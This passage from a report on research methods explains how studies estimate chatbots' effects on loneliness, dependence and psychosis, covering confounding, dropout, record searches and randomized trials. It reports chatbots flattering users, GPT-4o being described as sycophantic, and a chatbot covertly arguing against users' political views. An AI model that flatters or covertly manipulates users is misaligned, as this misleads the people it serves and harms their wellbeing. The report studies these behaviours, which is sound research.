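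The researchers compared the classifiers' labels with what users said about themselves, using about 400 people who had both survey answers and enough English conversations to check. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend more often triggered the broad classifiers and the ones for affection, seeking support and treating the chatbot as human. This is better evidence than checking the labels with another language model, because the answers came from the users. But it concerns group averages, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers would pick out the right individual. It also doesn't test whether the classifiers detect harm, because calling ChatGPT a friend is not a harm.

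For each heavy user with at least 14 days of use, the researchers also fitted a straight line to the daily rate for each classifier. Most lines were flat or sloped down, and a small group sloped up. The downward slopes may partly reflect how people entered the group. If someone joins on a day of unusually heavy use, perhaps after a quarrel, later days will tend to look calmer whatever the chatbot does. Phang and colleagues say they knew too little about the people whose emotional use was growing to tell whether the model or events in their lives had caused the growth.

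### If lonely people use chatbots more

A single survey can make a chatbot look dangerous even if it has no effect on loneliness, because lonely people may be more likely to use it. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect (loneliness) produces the supposed cause (chatbot use). For example, suppose 600 of 2,000 adults are lonely, and 40 percent of the lonely adults use the chatbot for company, compared with 10 percent of the others. The survey will find that 63 percent of users are lonely, against 22 percent of non-users, even though the chatbot made no one lonelier.

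Following people over time deals with this, because the researcher can count only the new cases that appear over, say, six months among the 1,400 people who were not lonely at the start. If users and non-users are otherwise alike, the rate of new cases will be the same in both groups.

People who use the chatbot may differ from those who don't. Suppose the chatbot still has no effect on anyone, but 200 of the 1,400 people are in a relationship that is falling apart. Of the 200, 80 use the chatbot, compared with 60 of the other 1,200. Forty percent of the 200 become lonely, compared with 5 percent of the others.

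| Who the researcher compares | Lonely among users | Lonely among non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in a single survey | 240 of 380 (63%) | 360 of 1,620 (22%) |
| People not lonely at the start, six months later | 35 of 140 (25%) | 105 of 1,260 (8%) |
| The same, relationship falling apart | 32 of 80 (40%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |
| The same, no such trouble | 3 of 60 (5%) | 57 of 1,140 (5%) |

In the second row, users appear to have three times the risk of non-users even after six months of follow-up. The gap disappears once the researcher separates the troubled relationships from the rest, but that requires asking about them and getting honest answers. If only half of the people in trouble admit it, the "no such trouble" group will contain the other half. Its rates will then be 19 percent for users and about 7 percent for non-users, so adjusting for the badly measured cause removes little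 of the bias.

Repeated surveys also let researchers compare each person's good months with their bad months. This controls for anything about a person that stays the same, such as shyness, but not for events between surveys that affect both loneliness and use, such as a breakup.

The error can also make a chatbot look better than it is, because people may start using one when they are at their loneliest, and many would have felt better a few months later anyway.

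Some adjustments hide the harm that researchers are trying to measure. If a chatbot makes people lonelier by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends, comparing only people who see their friends equally often will hide this effect. If a study starts with people who have already used a chatbot for a year, their first loneliness score may include some of the chatbot's effect, which the researcher then subtracts as a starting difference.

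Real data contain many possible confounders. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and could explain about half of the variation in their loneliness. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, while neuroticism and the size of people's social networks were among the factors that mattered. Diel and colleagues describe a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In that group, at least, reverse causation seems to explain much of the link between dependence and poor mental health.

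### Two studies that lasted a year

The pattern in adults is less clear. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months, asking how often they had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that between 26 and 30 percent had done so in each wave. The study therefore had a large comparison group of people who had not.

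Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with one question about emotional isolation and found that people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later. Greater chatbot use also predicted feeling more isolated four months later. With a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

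The second direction, from chatbots to loneliness, appeared only with the single question about isolation. A feeling of isolation may change within four months, while a person's wider sense of connection changes too slowly for the study to detect. The result could also come from measurement error. A single question measures isolation roughly, so adjusting for people's earlier isolation removes only part of its influence, as with the half-admitted relationship trouble above, and the rest can look like an effect of the chatbot. The broader measure, which Folk and Dunn describe as more stable, should suffer less from this problem, and it showed no detectable effect. They call their analysis exploratory and urge caution, which seems right. The first direction, from loneliness to chatbots, is the safer finding because it appeared with both measures.

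Folk and Dunn also recorded life events. Hedrih reports that a breakup tended to precede a drop in social connection, but that people who had been through one did not go on to use chatbots more. This is some evidence against the explanation in the invented example, though a slowly failing relationship would not be recorded as an event.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied a group with far more exposure. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. They measured well-being with a set of statements such as "I feel lonely" and "I am satisfied with my life".

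People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial companionship use. So reliance may grow out of use that began for other reasons.

The results for well-being need more care. Use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. Zhang and colleagues found an indirect one: people who used the chatbots more at the start also used them more at the end, and heavier use at the end went with lower well-being. A similar chain ran through time spent with other people. The numbers are standardized, which means that they count in standard deviations. One standard deviation more intensive use went with 0.17 less time with people in person, and each standard deviation of that time went with about 0.14 more well-being:

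−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Answers to the life-satisfaction statement had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points in the second survey, so 0.02 standard deviations would be less than a twentieth of a point.

The order of events is a bigger difficulty than the size. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, and their survey a year earlier had not asked about time with other people. A man who became depressed between the surveys might have seen his friends less, talked to a chatbot more and reported lower well-being, all because of the depression. The data fit this explanation as well as they fit the idea that chatbots displace friends. A third survey would let researchers check whether heavier chatbot use came before the drop in time with other people.

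The comparison group is also weak. Everyone had used Character.AI for more than a month before the study began, and half of them for more than a year, so the sample excluded anyone who tried it, felt worse and left within weeks. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots, but they chose to stop, perhaps because their lives had improved.

Neither study had usage logs like OpenAI's, so both relied on what people remembered. Random forgetting tends to make a real link look weaker. Mood can create a false one, since someone who feels low on the day of the survey may report both more loneliness and more evenings alone with a chatbot. Logs would remove this problem from the measure of use, but not of loneliness. Zhang and colleagues changed one of their questions between surveys. At first people chose a single main purpose for using the chatbots, and a year later they rated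 several, so the new question could partly explain an apparent change in companionship. The researchers also could not tell whether Character.AI had altered its models during the year.

### The people who do not come back

Only 37 percent of Zhang and colleagues' participants answered the second survey, mostly because about 60 percent of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. But the participants who returned had lower well-being at the start and used chatbots less intensively than those who did not. A person whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average had about 37 percent lower odds of returning.

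Dropout can distort even a before-and-after comparison. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. If the first average includes the people who later dropped out, some of that fall came from happier people leaving rather than anyone becoming less happy.

Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which uses people's answers to the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning, then adds a term based on that chance to the main analysis. The correction is more credible if there is a variable that affects whether people return but not their well-being. The number of tasks people had previously completed on Prolific could be such a variable, because it strongly predicted who came back and there is no obvious reason for it to affect well-being.

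No such method can correct for a reason for leaving that nobody measured. Suppose 1,000 people start a study and 50 of them become severely lonely. If 20 percent of those 50 answer the second survey and 40 percent of the others do, the researcher will have 390 answers, 10 of them from severely lonely people. The rate of severe loneliness will appear to be 2.6 percent when it is actually 5 percent. The 50 people may have answered the first survey just as the others did, so the correction could miss the problem entirely.

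Folk and Dunn's study lost people as well. Of 2,149 who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four.

Surveys will seldom include the most serious cases. People in the middle of a psychotic episode are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about their chatbot, and there are very few of them. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, so a study with 2,149 participants would include one or two such people.

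### Searching psychiatric records

Hospitals hold records on people who are too ill for surveys. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched about 10.7 million notes on the 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm, meaning that a chatbot might have contributed to symptoms. Eleven of these cases involved delusions, six suicidality or self-harm, and five eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

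The 38 cases are 0.07 percent of the 53,974 patients, but that percentage doesn't measure the risk. Clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the notes contain only what patients happened to mention and clinicians happened to write down. The denominator is also wrong because it includes patients who had never used a chatbot. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that hardly any estimates exist of how many psychiatric patients use chatbots for their mental health. If 20 percent of the Danish patients used a chatbot for any purpose, the 38 cases would be 0.35 percent of users, and if half did, 0.14 percent. The notes also can't show how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. Someone with paranoid delusions, for example, might have built them around something else.

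Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes describing potentially harmful use became clearly more common over time. Chatbots also became far more popular over the same years, and clinicians heard more about them, so the rise doesn't show that the danger to each user grew.

A second search, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, looked only at patients with psychosis. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026) covers records from December 2022 to April 2026 and identifies 73 patients whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. Three raters sorted them:

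- 28 had what the raters judged to be AI psychosis, in which conversations with a chatbot seemed to have played a part in the illness.
- 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had talked to one.
- 17 had used AI without apparent ill effect.

The middle group shows why a keyword search is only a first step, because counting every psychotic patient with a delusion about AI would have doubled the number of cases.

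In the first group, 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other two groups. People may be most vulnerable to chatbots early in the illness, or clinicians may question new patients more thoroughly and so hear about chatbots more often. For 18 of the 28, the raters thought the chatbot had amplified an existing problem, but this doesn't show how ill these patients would have become without it.

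The Vanderbilt researchers also note that most cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was responsible, because more than half of the study period fell after the release. Most cases would have come after the release even if the rate had stayed constant, and growing use would have raised that share further.

Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes how John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never reached his clinic. His experience is compatible with the Danish figures. Thirty-eight cases in under three years, in a region of 1.4 million people, is a little more than one a month across all of its psychiatric services, so most clinicians would see none.

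Searches of psychiatric records would be much more useful if hospitals asked every new psychiatric patient about chatbot use. Researchers could then compare users with non-users who had the same diagnosis. The searches would still miss everyone who never sought treatment.

### How common is the harm?

Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles on how chatbots might harm mental health and concluded that nobody knows how often most of these harms occur. Of 36 articles on dependence, 19 were surveys that looked for correlations at a single point in time, and only one observed people over time without experimenting on them. Of seven articles on AI psychosis, six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots' replies to scripted prompts. The reviewers stopped looking for articles in November 2025, so they missed newer work, including the Vanderbilt search. They also excluded studies that were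 mainly about benefits, and they warn against reading the review as showing that chatbots do more harm than good.

The available figures differ widely. One survey in the review found light to moderate dependence in 76 percent of 1,000 chatbot users. OpenAI's figure for emotional reliance, 0.15 percent of weekly users, is about 500 times lower. Both could be accurate, because the survey counted people whose answers passed a low threshold on a questionnaire, while OpenAI counted people whose messages showed signs of heightened attachment within a single week. Neither figure measures how many users have lost sleep, friends or work because of a chatbot.

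Researchers could invite a few hundred users from across the range of questionnaire scores to a clinical interview, with interviewers who did not know the scores. The interviews would show at what score, if any, attachment starts to disrupt people's lives. If the same users agreed to share their logs, researchers could also count the people in difficulty whom OpenAI's classifiers had missed.

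## Randomly assigning how people use a chatbot

In the follow-up studies, people decided for themselves how much to use a chatbot, so whatever drew them to it could also have made them lonely. A randomized experiment leaves that decision to chance. Of the 1,400 invented people who were not lonely at the start, 200 were in relationships that were falling apart. If a computer splits the 1,400 at random into two groups of 700 and gives one group the chatbot, each group will contain about 100 of those 200, usually between 87 and 113. The researcher doesn't have to ask about the relationships or even suspect that they matter. The same is true of shyness, debt and anything else that differed between people before the split.

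The group without the chatbot therefore shows roughly what would have happened to the other group without it. If the chatbot has no effect, about 10 percent of each group will become lonely. Even if chance puts 113 of the people in troubled relationships in one group and 87 in the other, the rates will be about 11 and 9 percent. When people chose for themselves, the rates were 25 and 8 percent. Larger groups also reduce chance differences, but not those caused by confounding.

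### Comparing people as assigned

Some people given the chatbot will never open it. Dropping them from the analysis can create a false effect, even though the chatbot can't have affected them. Suppose 280 of the 700 never open it, while all 100 people with troubled relationships do. Troubled relationships are then much more common among the 420 who remain. Even if the chatbot does nothing, 13 percent of those 420 will become lonely, compared with 10 percent of the other group.

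The remedy is to count everyone in the group that chance put them in. The result is the intention-to-treat effect:

intention-to-treat effect = average outcome of everyone assigned to the chatbot − average outcome of everyone assigned to go without it

The intention-to-treat effect is smaller than the effect on people who used the chatbot. If 60 percent of the people assigned to use it do so, and their risk of loneliness rises by five percentage points, the intention-to-treat effect is three points. A government deciding whether schools should offer a chatbot would want the three-point figure, since some pupils will ignore the chatbot too, while a parent whose daughter uses one every night would want the five-point figure.

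### Choosing what to vary

Most trials vary how the chatbot behaves. In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found lower social satisfaction among people with a sycophantic chatbot. They used the same model, GPT-4o, for every version and instructed the sycophantic one to agree with users. Language models tend to flatter people even without being told to, so the team used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies. For the challenging version, they inserted a hidden exchange in which a user had asked the model to point out flaws in reasoning.

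In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, rather than relying on instructions, which users can sometimes talk a chatbot out of. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, made the model warm, personal and prone to claiming feelings and experiences. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They tested five strengths from −1 to +1. Users' attachment peaked at +0.5 and was lower at full strength, so a trial of only the two extremes would have missed the peak. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 sits at about +0.28 on this scale.

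Whether a chatbot looks harmful can depend on what it is compared with. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Each day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student reported less loneliness afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. This suggests that the chatbot didn't help, but without the journal group it might have looked harmful, because its users ended up lonelier than the students who texted each other.

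The amount of use is harder to assign. Researchers can require a minimum, but people who want to talk for longer will do so. Kirk and colleagues ran one trial with a month of conversations and another with a single conversation, but they did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

### Participants, time and outcomes

A representative sample contains few of the people who rely on chatbots most. Of the 2,028 British adults in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 33 percent had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 percent did so daily, which is about 80 people, or about 16 for each version of the chatbot. Researchers could instead recruit heavy users and run a deactivation experiment, in which some of them lose access to the chatbot for a time.

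The length of a trial matters because people's first impressions of a chatbot fade. In the first session, Kirk and colleagues' participants rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. A trial that ended on the first day would have made the lasting appeal of warmer chatbots look almost three times as large as it was. Developers who train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations risk the same mistake.

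Researchers should publish their outcomes and planned analysis before collecting data. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes and the chatbot affects none of them, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Ibrahim and colleagues registered four primary outcomes and marked others as exploratory. They also listed where they departed from the plan. For example, they left people's initial preference for AI advice out of one analysis because the question had been about chatbots in general, then confirmed that including it led to the same conclusion.

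Kirk and colleagues had ethics approval, obtained informed consent and monitored participants' welfare throughout. Such protections, like the filter in the British advice trial, make a trial safer than ordinary use, so its results will probably understate the worst harms. Researchers can't assign people to a chatbot they expect to injure them, but a developer can give a random half of its users a version it believes is safer. The other half keep the existing version, and the difference in harm between the two halves estimates how much harm the change prevents.

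### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, give the full results of the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that supplied the four questionnaires in the previous section. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Chance decided two things for each person:

- Modality: text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice.
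- Conversation type: open-ended, personal or non-personal.

This 3×3 design makes nine groups of about 109 people. Every person counts in both comparisons, so each modality and each conversation type has about 327 people. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages in total, or about 11 per person per day.

How small an effect could such a trial detect? Its power is the chance that it will find a real effect of a given size. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, the smallest detectable difference between two groups of n people is roughly

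2.8 × SD × √(2/n)

where SD is the standard deviation of the outcome. With 327 people in each group, this comes to 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's initial scores can lower it considerably, because much of the variation between people was there from the start.

Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness or contact with other people. Participants assigned to personal conversations finished with slightly lower emotional dependence (a coefficient of −0.09, with a 95 percent interval from −0.18 to 0.00) and problematic use (−0.04). Both differences are tiny, and the first is borderline statistically significant. Overall, the researchers concluded that the conditions had no significant effects.

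They also found that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse results on all four outcomes. This finding got much of the attention, but it is not randomized evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to talk or type but chose how long to do it. A man whose girlfriend left him in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT for longer and felt lonelier because of the breakup. The link with problematic use is also partly circular, since someone who tries to cut down and fails will have used the chatbot more. To learn whether extra time does harm, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to five minutes a day and others to 30, then compare the two groups regardless of how long each person actually used it.

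The first version of the paper, from March 2025, shows how adjusting for the amount of use can mislead even in a randomized comparison. Its main analyses adjusted for daily use, and voice chatbots appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though the advantage shrank among heavy users. But the assigned chatbot may itself affect how long people talk. Suppose 40 of 100 people in each group end up lonely regardless of the chatbot. With text, only the lonely people talk for more than ten minutes a day. Voice is more enjoyable, so 40 of the others do too. Among people who talk that long, everyone using text is lonely but only half of those using voice are, even though the type of chatbot had no effect on loneliness.

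| Lonely at the end | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as assigned | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| More than ten minutes a day | 40 of 40 | 40 of 80 |
| Ten minutes or less | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |

Voice seems to halve loneliness among people who talk for more than ten minutes, although it made no difference to anyone. The main analyses in the October 2025 revision no longer adjust for daily use. The early finding that voice protects people should not be cited as a result of the trial.

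The nine ways of using ChatGPT in the trial led to similar results on average. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT itself makes people lonelier.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned how warm the chatbot was, whether it could draw on earlier conversations, and whether participants discussed personal and emotional matters or British policy debates. About 89 percent of participants completed the trial. The table compares the two warmer versions of the chatbot with the two colder ones.

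| Outcome | Difference with a warmer chatbot |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Relying on it, for example by acting on its advice | +2.7 points |
| Sadness when the conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being) | 0.00 standard deviations |
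| Social health (loneliness and social contact) | +0.04 standard deviations |

Neither of the last two differences was distinguishable from zero. A warmer chatbot made people more attached to it but did not measurably change their health. Calling that a harm requires a further argument, for instance that people lost time they would have spent on something better. The sadness is also hard to interpret because it rose mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. At the end, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, though perhaps many did so only out of politeness.

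The topic of conversation did affect emotional health, but the effect was very small. After a month, people who discussed personal matters scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.01 lower. Compared with people in the other trial, who had only one conversation, those who discussed personal matters did no worse, while those who discussed politics did better. So people who had emotional conversations may have missed a benefit of talking about politics rather than been harmed. This interpretation is less certain than the effect itself, because people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

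Kirk and colleagues looked for people whose sadness at parting from the chatbot grew over the month while their enjoyment of it fell. They regarded this pattern as a sign of developing dependency and found it in 23 percent of participants. The study also reports a "number needed to harm", the number of people who must receive something for one more person to be affected, calculated as 1 divided by the difference in risk. For every 23 people who had a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, one more person showed the pattern, a difference of about four percentage points. With both a warmer chatbot and emotional topics, the number needed to harm fell to 11.

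But the pattern comes from changes in questionnaire answers, and nobody checked whether these people lost sleep, friends or work. In this report's terms, the pattern indicates harm potential. The evidence for the first figure is also rather weak. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase, and got a p-value of 0.025. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.05.

### Three weeks of flattery

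Ibrahim and colleagues had people in their three chatbot groups hold 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose topics that involved something unwise the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Flattery is more likely to mislead people on such topics, which makes an effect easier to detect, but most everyday conversations carry less risk.

Only one of the four primary outcomes differed detectably between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots. People rated, on a seven-point scale, how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic chatbot, a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the standard deviation) of 0.19. The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on how well people felt others understood them (d = −0.08), their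 willingness to admit that they might be wrong (d = 0.01) or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person (d = 0.06).

The fall in social satisfaction was about the same size (d = 0.20), so around 58 percent of people with the neutral chatbot would report more satisfaction than the average person with the sycophantic one. This result is somewhat less certain because social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome. The researchers corrected for comparing several chatbots within each hypothesis, but not for the number of outcomes they examined. A second trial with social satisfaction as its main outcome would resolve much of this doubt.

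They also tried to explain the fall. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by other people, and the researchers used a statistical analysis to attribute 41 percent of the fall to this narrower gap. But they had randomly assigned only the chatbots, so something else could have caused both the narrower gap and the fall. For example, a woman who quarrelled with her sister during the trial might have felt both less understood by people and less satisfied with her social life. The explanation is plausible, but it has the same weakness as the link between heavy use and loneliness in the ChatGPT trial.

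Dropout can undo some of the benefit of random assignment, because researchers can't compare outcomes they never collected. About 16 percent of people with a chatbot did not complete every session, and 10 percent of those without one did not complete both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout across conditions, but their statistics (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36) fit a test of three groups, not four, so the test probably covered only the chatbot groups. That result supports the comparison between sycophantic and neutral chatbots, but is little evidence about comparisons with the group that had no chatbot. The analysis assumes that people who dropped out would have answered like those who stayed and had given similar earlier answers.

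In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. So outside a trial, the people who use a sycophantic chatbot will mostly be those who like it, and they may respond differently from the average participant.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Choice makes an even larger difference in research on persuasion. Experiments such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) assign people to a conversation in which the chatbot tries to change their minds. Real users may never have such a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three arrangements:

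- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, for eight weeks
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Assuming three groups of equal size and no adjustment for earlier opinions, the interval around the covert effect would run from about −0.05 to 0.12. The true covert effect could therefore be zero, but it is very unlikely to be nearly as large as the effect of the open conversation.

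Covert arguments may still persuade the people who hear them. Everyone in the third group had the persuasive conversation, but the covert chatbot could argue its side only if the subject came up. If it came up with only a fifth of the participants, an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations on them would average out to 0.034 across the whole group. The group-wide average is the right figure for the question Velez and colleagues ask, which is how much a covertly biased chatbot could sway the public. They conclude that experiments with assigned persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have a debate.

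Their result covers one economic policy. A chatbot might have more influence on a subject that users raise every day, such as a relationship, or on one they have no opinion about yet.

### How many people a rare harm requires

All these trials measured outcomes on which nearly everyone has a score. A suicide attempt or a first psychotic episode happens to very few people, so a trial needs far more participants to detect a change. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, the number needed in each group is approximately

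n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the risk without the model and p₂ is the risk with it. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Suppose a chatbot doubles the risk of a psychiatric emergency from 1 to 2 in 10,000 over the course of a trial:

n = 7.85 × (0.00009999 + 0.00019996) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

The trial would need about 470,000 people to observe roughly 24 emergencies in one group and 47 in the other. Other risks give very different numbers:

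| Risk without the model | Risk with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

The second row covers the invented chatbot that raised the risk of a breakup by one percentage point. A trial would have to be several times larger than any described here to detect that increase, even though breakups are common.

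These numbers assume that everyone follows their assignment. If only half the people given the chatbot use it, the risk in their group rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000 instead of 2 in 10,000, and the trial needs about 785,000 people per group.

A trial could be much smaller if it recruited people at higher risk. Among patients with a 1 percent risk, 2,300 per group would be enough to detect a doubling. But researchers have the most reason to keep these patients away from a chatbot that might harm them, so such a trial would be easier to justify if it compared a safer version with the current one. A company with hundreds of millions of users could also easily assign 470,000 of them to different versions. Finding out who had a psychiatric emergency would be much harder, because it would require consent and access to medical records.

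### What a null result excludes

When a trial finds no significant effect, its confidence interval shows which effect sizes are unlikely. Kirk and colleagues estimated that a warmer chatbot had zero effect on emotional health, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This is strong evidence against an average harm of, say, 0.2 standard deviations over a month. A null result from a much smaller trial would be weaker evidence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) studied 183 people. With two equal groups and no adjustment for initial scores, a trial of that size would have an interval extending about 0.29 standard deviations either side of its estimate. An estimate of zero would then be compatible with an effect larger than the fall in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

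A narrow interval around an average doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people. If a warmer chatbot made 2 percent of users worse by two standard deviations and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 standard deviations, which is within Kirk and colleagues' interval. To check for such harm, researchers have to compare how many people in each group got much worse, as the British advice trial did. This requires larger groups than comparing averages does.

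A trial of this size is too small to rule out the rarest harms. Even if none of the 2,028 participants had a psychotic episode during the month, the risk could still have been as high as 3/2,028, or about 0.15 percent. Among ten million users, that would be 15,000 people.

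## Removing access, and comparing users without a trial

Most of the trials described so far gave everyone a chatbot, so they compare one version or use with another. To study the effect of having no chatbot, researchers can run a deactivation experiment, which takes the product away from people who already use it. They could instead give a chatbot to people who have never used one, but such people are becoming scarce and may be unusual, and the trial would cover only their first weeks of use. Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, quotes the Stanford researcher Dora Zhao, whose team chose the deactivation design because AI assistants were already common and it wanted to study sustained use.

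### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. About 84 percent used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2 percent of the topics in their past conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. OpenAI funded the payments to participants but had no part in the design or analysis.

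The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 people, the control group, to stop for one day. Having the control group stop for a day made the purpose of the study harder to guess and gave both groups a similar reason to stay in the study. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. It could not detect the use of other assistants' phone apps, so the researchers relied on participants to report it.

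The table gives the difference between the groups, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | 14 days without AI compared with one | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | Narrowly not |
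| Daily time spent socializing | +0.13 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

The gap in time spent socializing widened significantly as the days went by, but the average difference was not significant. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly during the break or two weeks after it.

A difference of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If the break lowered everyone's loneliness by that amount, about 54 percent of the control group would be lonelier than the average person in the treatment group.

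Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI assistants displace small exchanges with other people. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe may call a relative instead. In 7.7 percent of the treatment group's written answers, people described turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, while in 42.3 percent they reported little or no change in their social lives. The researchers found that changes in social contact during the first week statistically accounted for part of the later fall in loneliness. Like Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation of the effect of flattery, this finding is not randomized evidence.

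### How firm the estimate is

The researchers recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the 0.10 they found. Surveying everyone repeatedly made the final estimate precise enough to detect smaller effects. If the reported p-value of 0.028 is two-sided, the standard error is about 0.045, and the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.19 to −0.01. An estimate would then have to be about 0.09 or larger to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05, the result would usually not have been significant, and any significant result would have overstated the effect by at least three-quarters. The same calculation for the follow-up gives an interval from about −0.30 to −0.03, so the apparent growth from 0.10 to 0.16 could easily be chance.

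Dropout is a bigger worry because it differed between the groups. At the end of the two weeks, 85.9 percent of the treatment group completed the survey, compared with 74.3 percent of the controls. The payments may explain the gap, since the treatment group stood to earn an $80 bonus for complying and the control group only $5.71. If controls with busy social lives were more likely to drop out, those who remained would be lonelier than the original group, and the break would look beneficial even if it did nothing.

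Lee bounds show how much damage this could do. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, a plan for a large French trial, intend to use them if their groups drop out at different rates. Applied to the American trial, the method works like this:

1. Work out the surplus. The treatment group kept 11.7 percentage points more of its members, which is about 36 of the 263 who finished.
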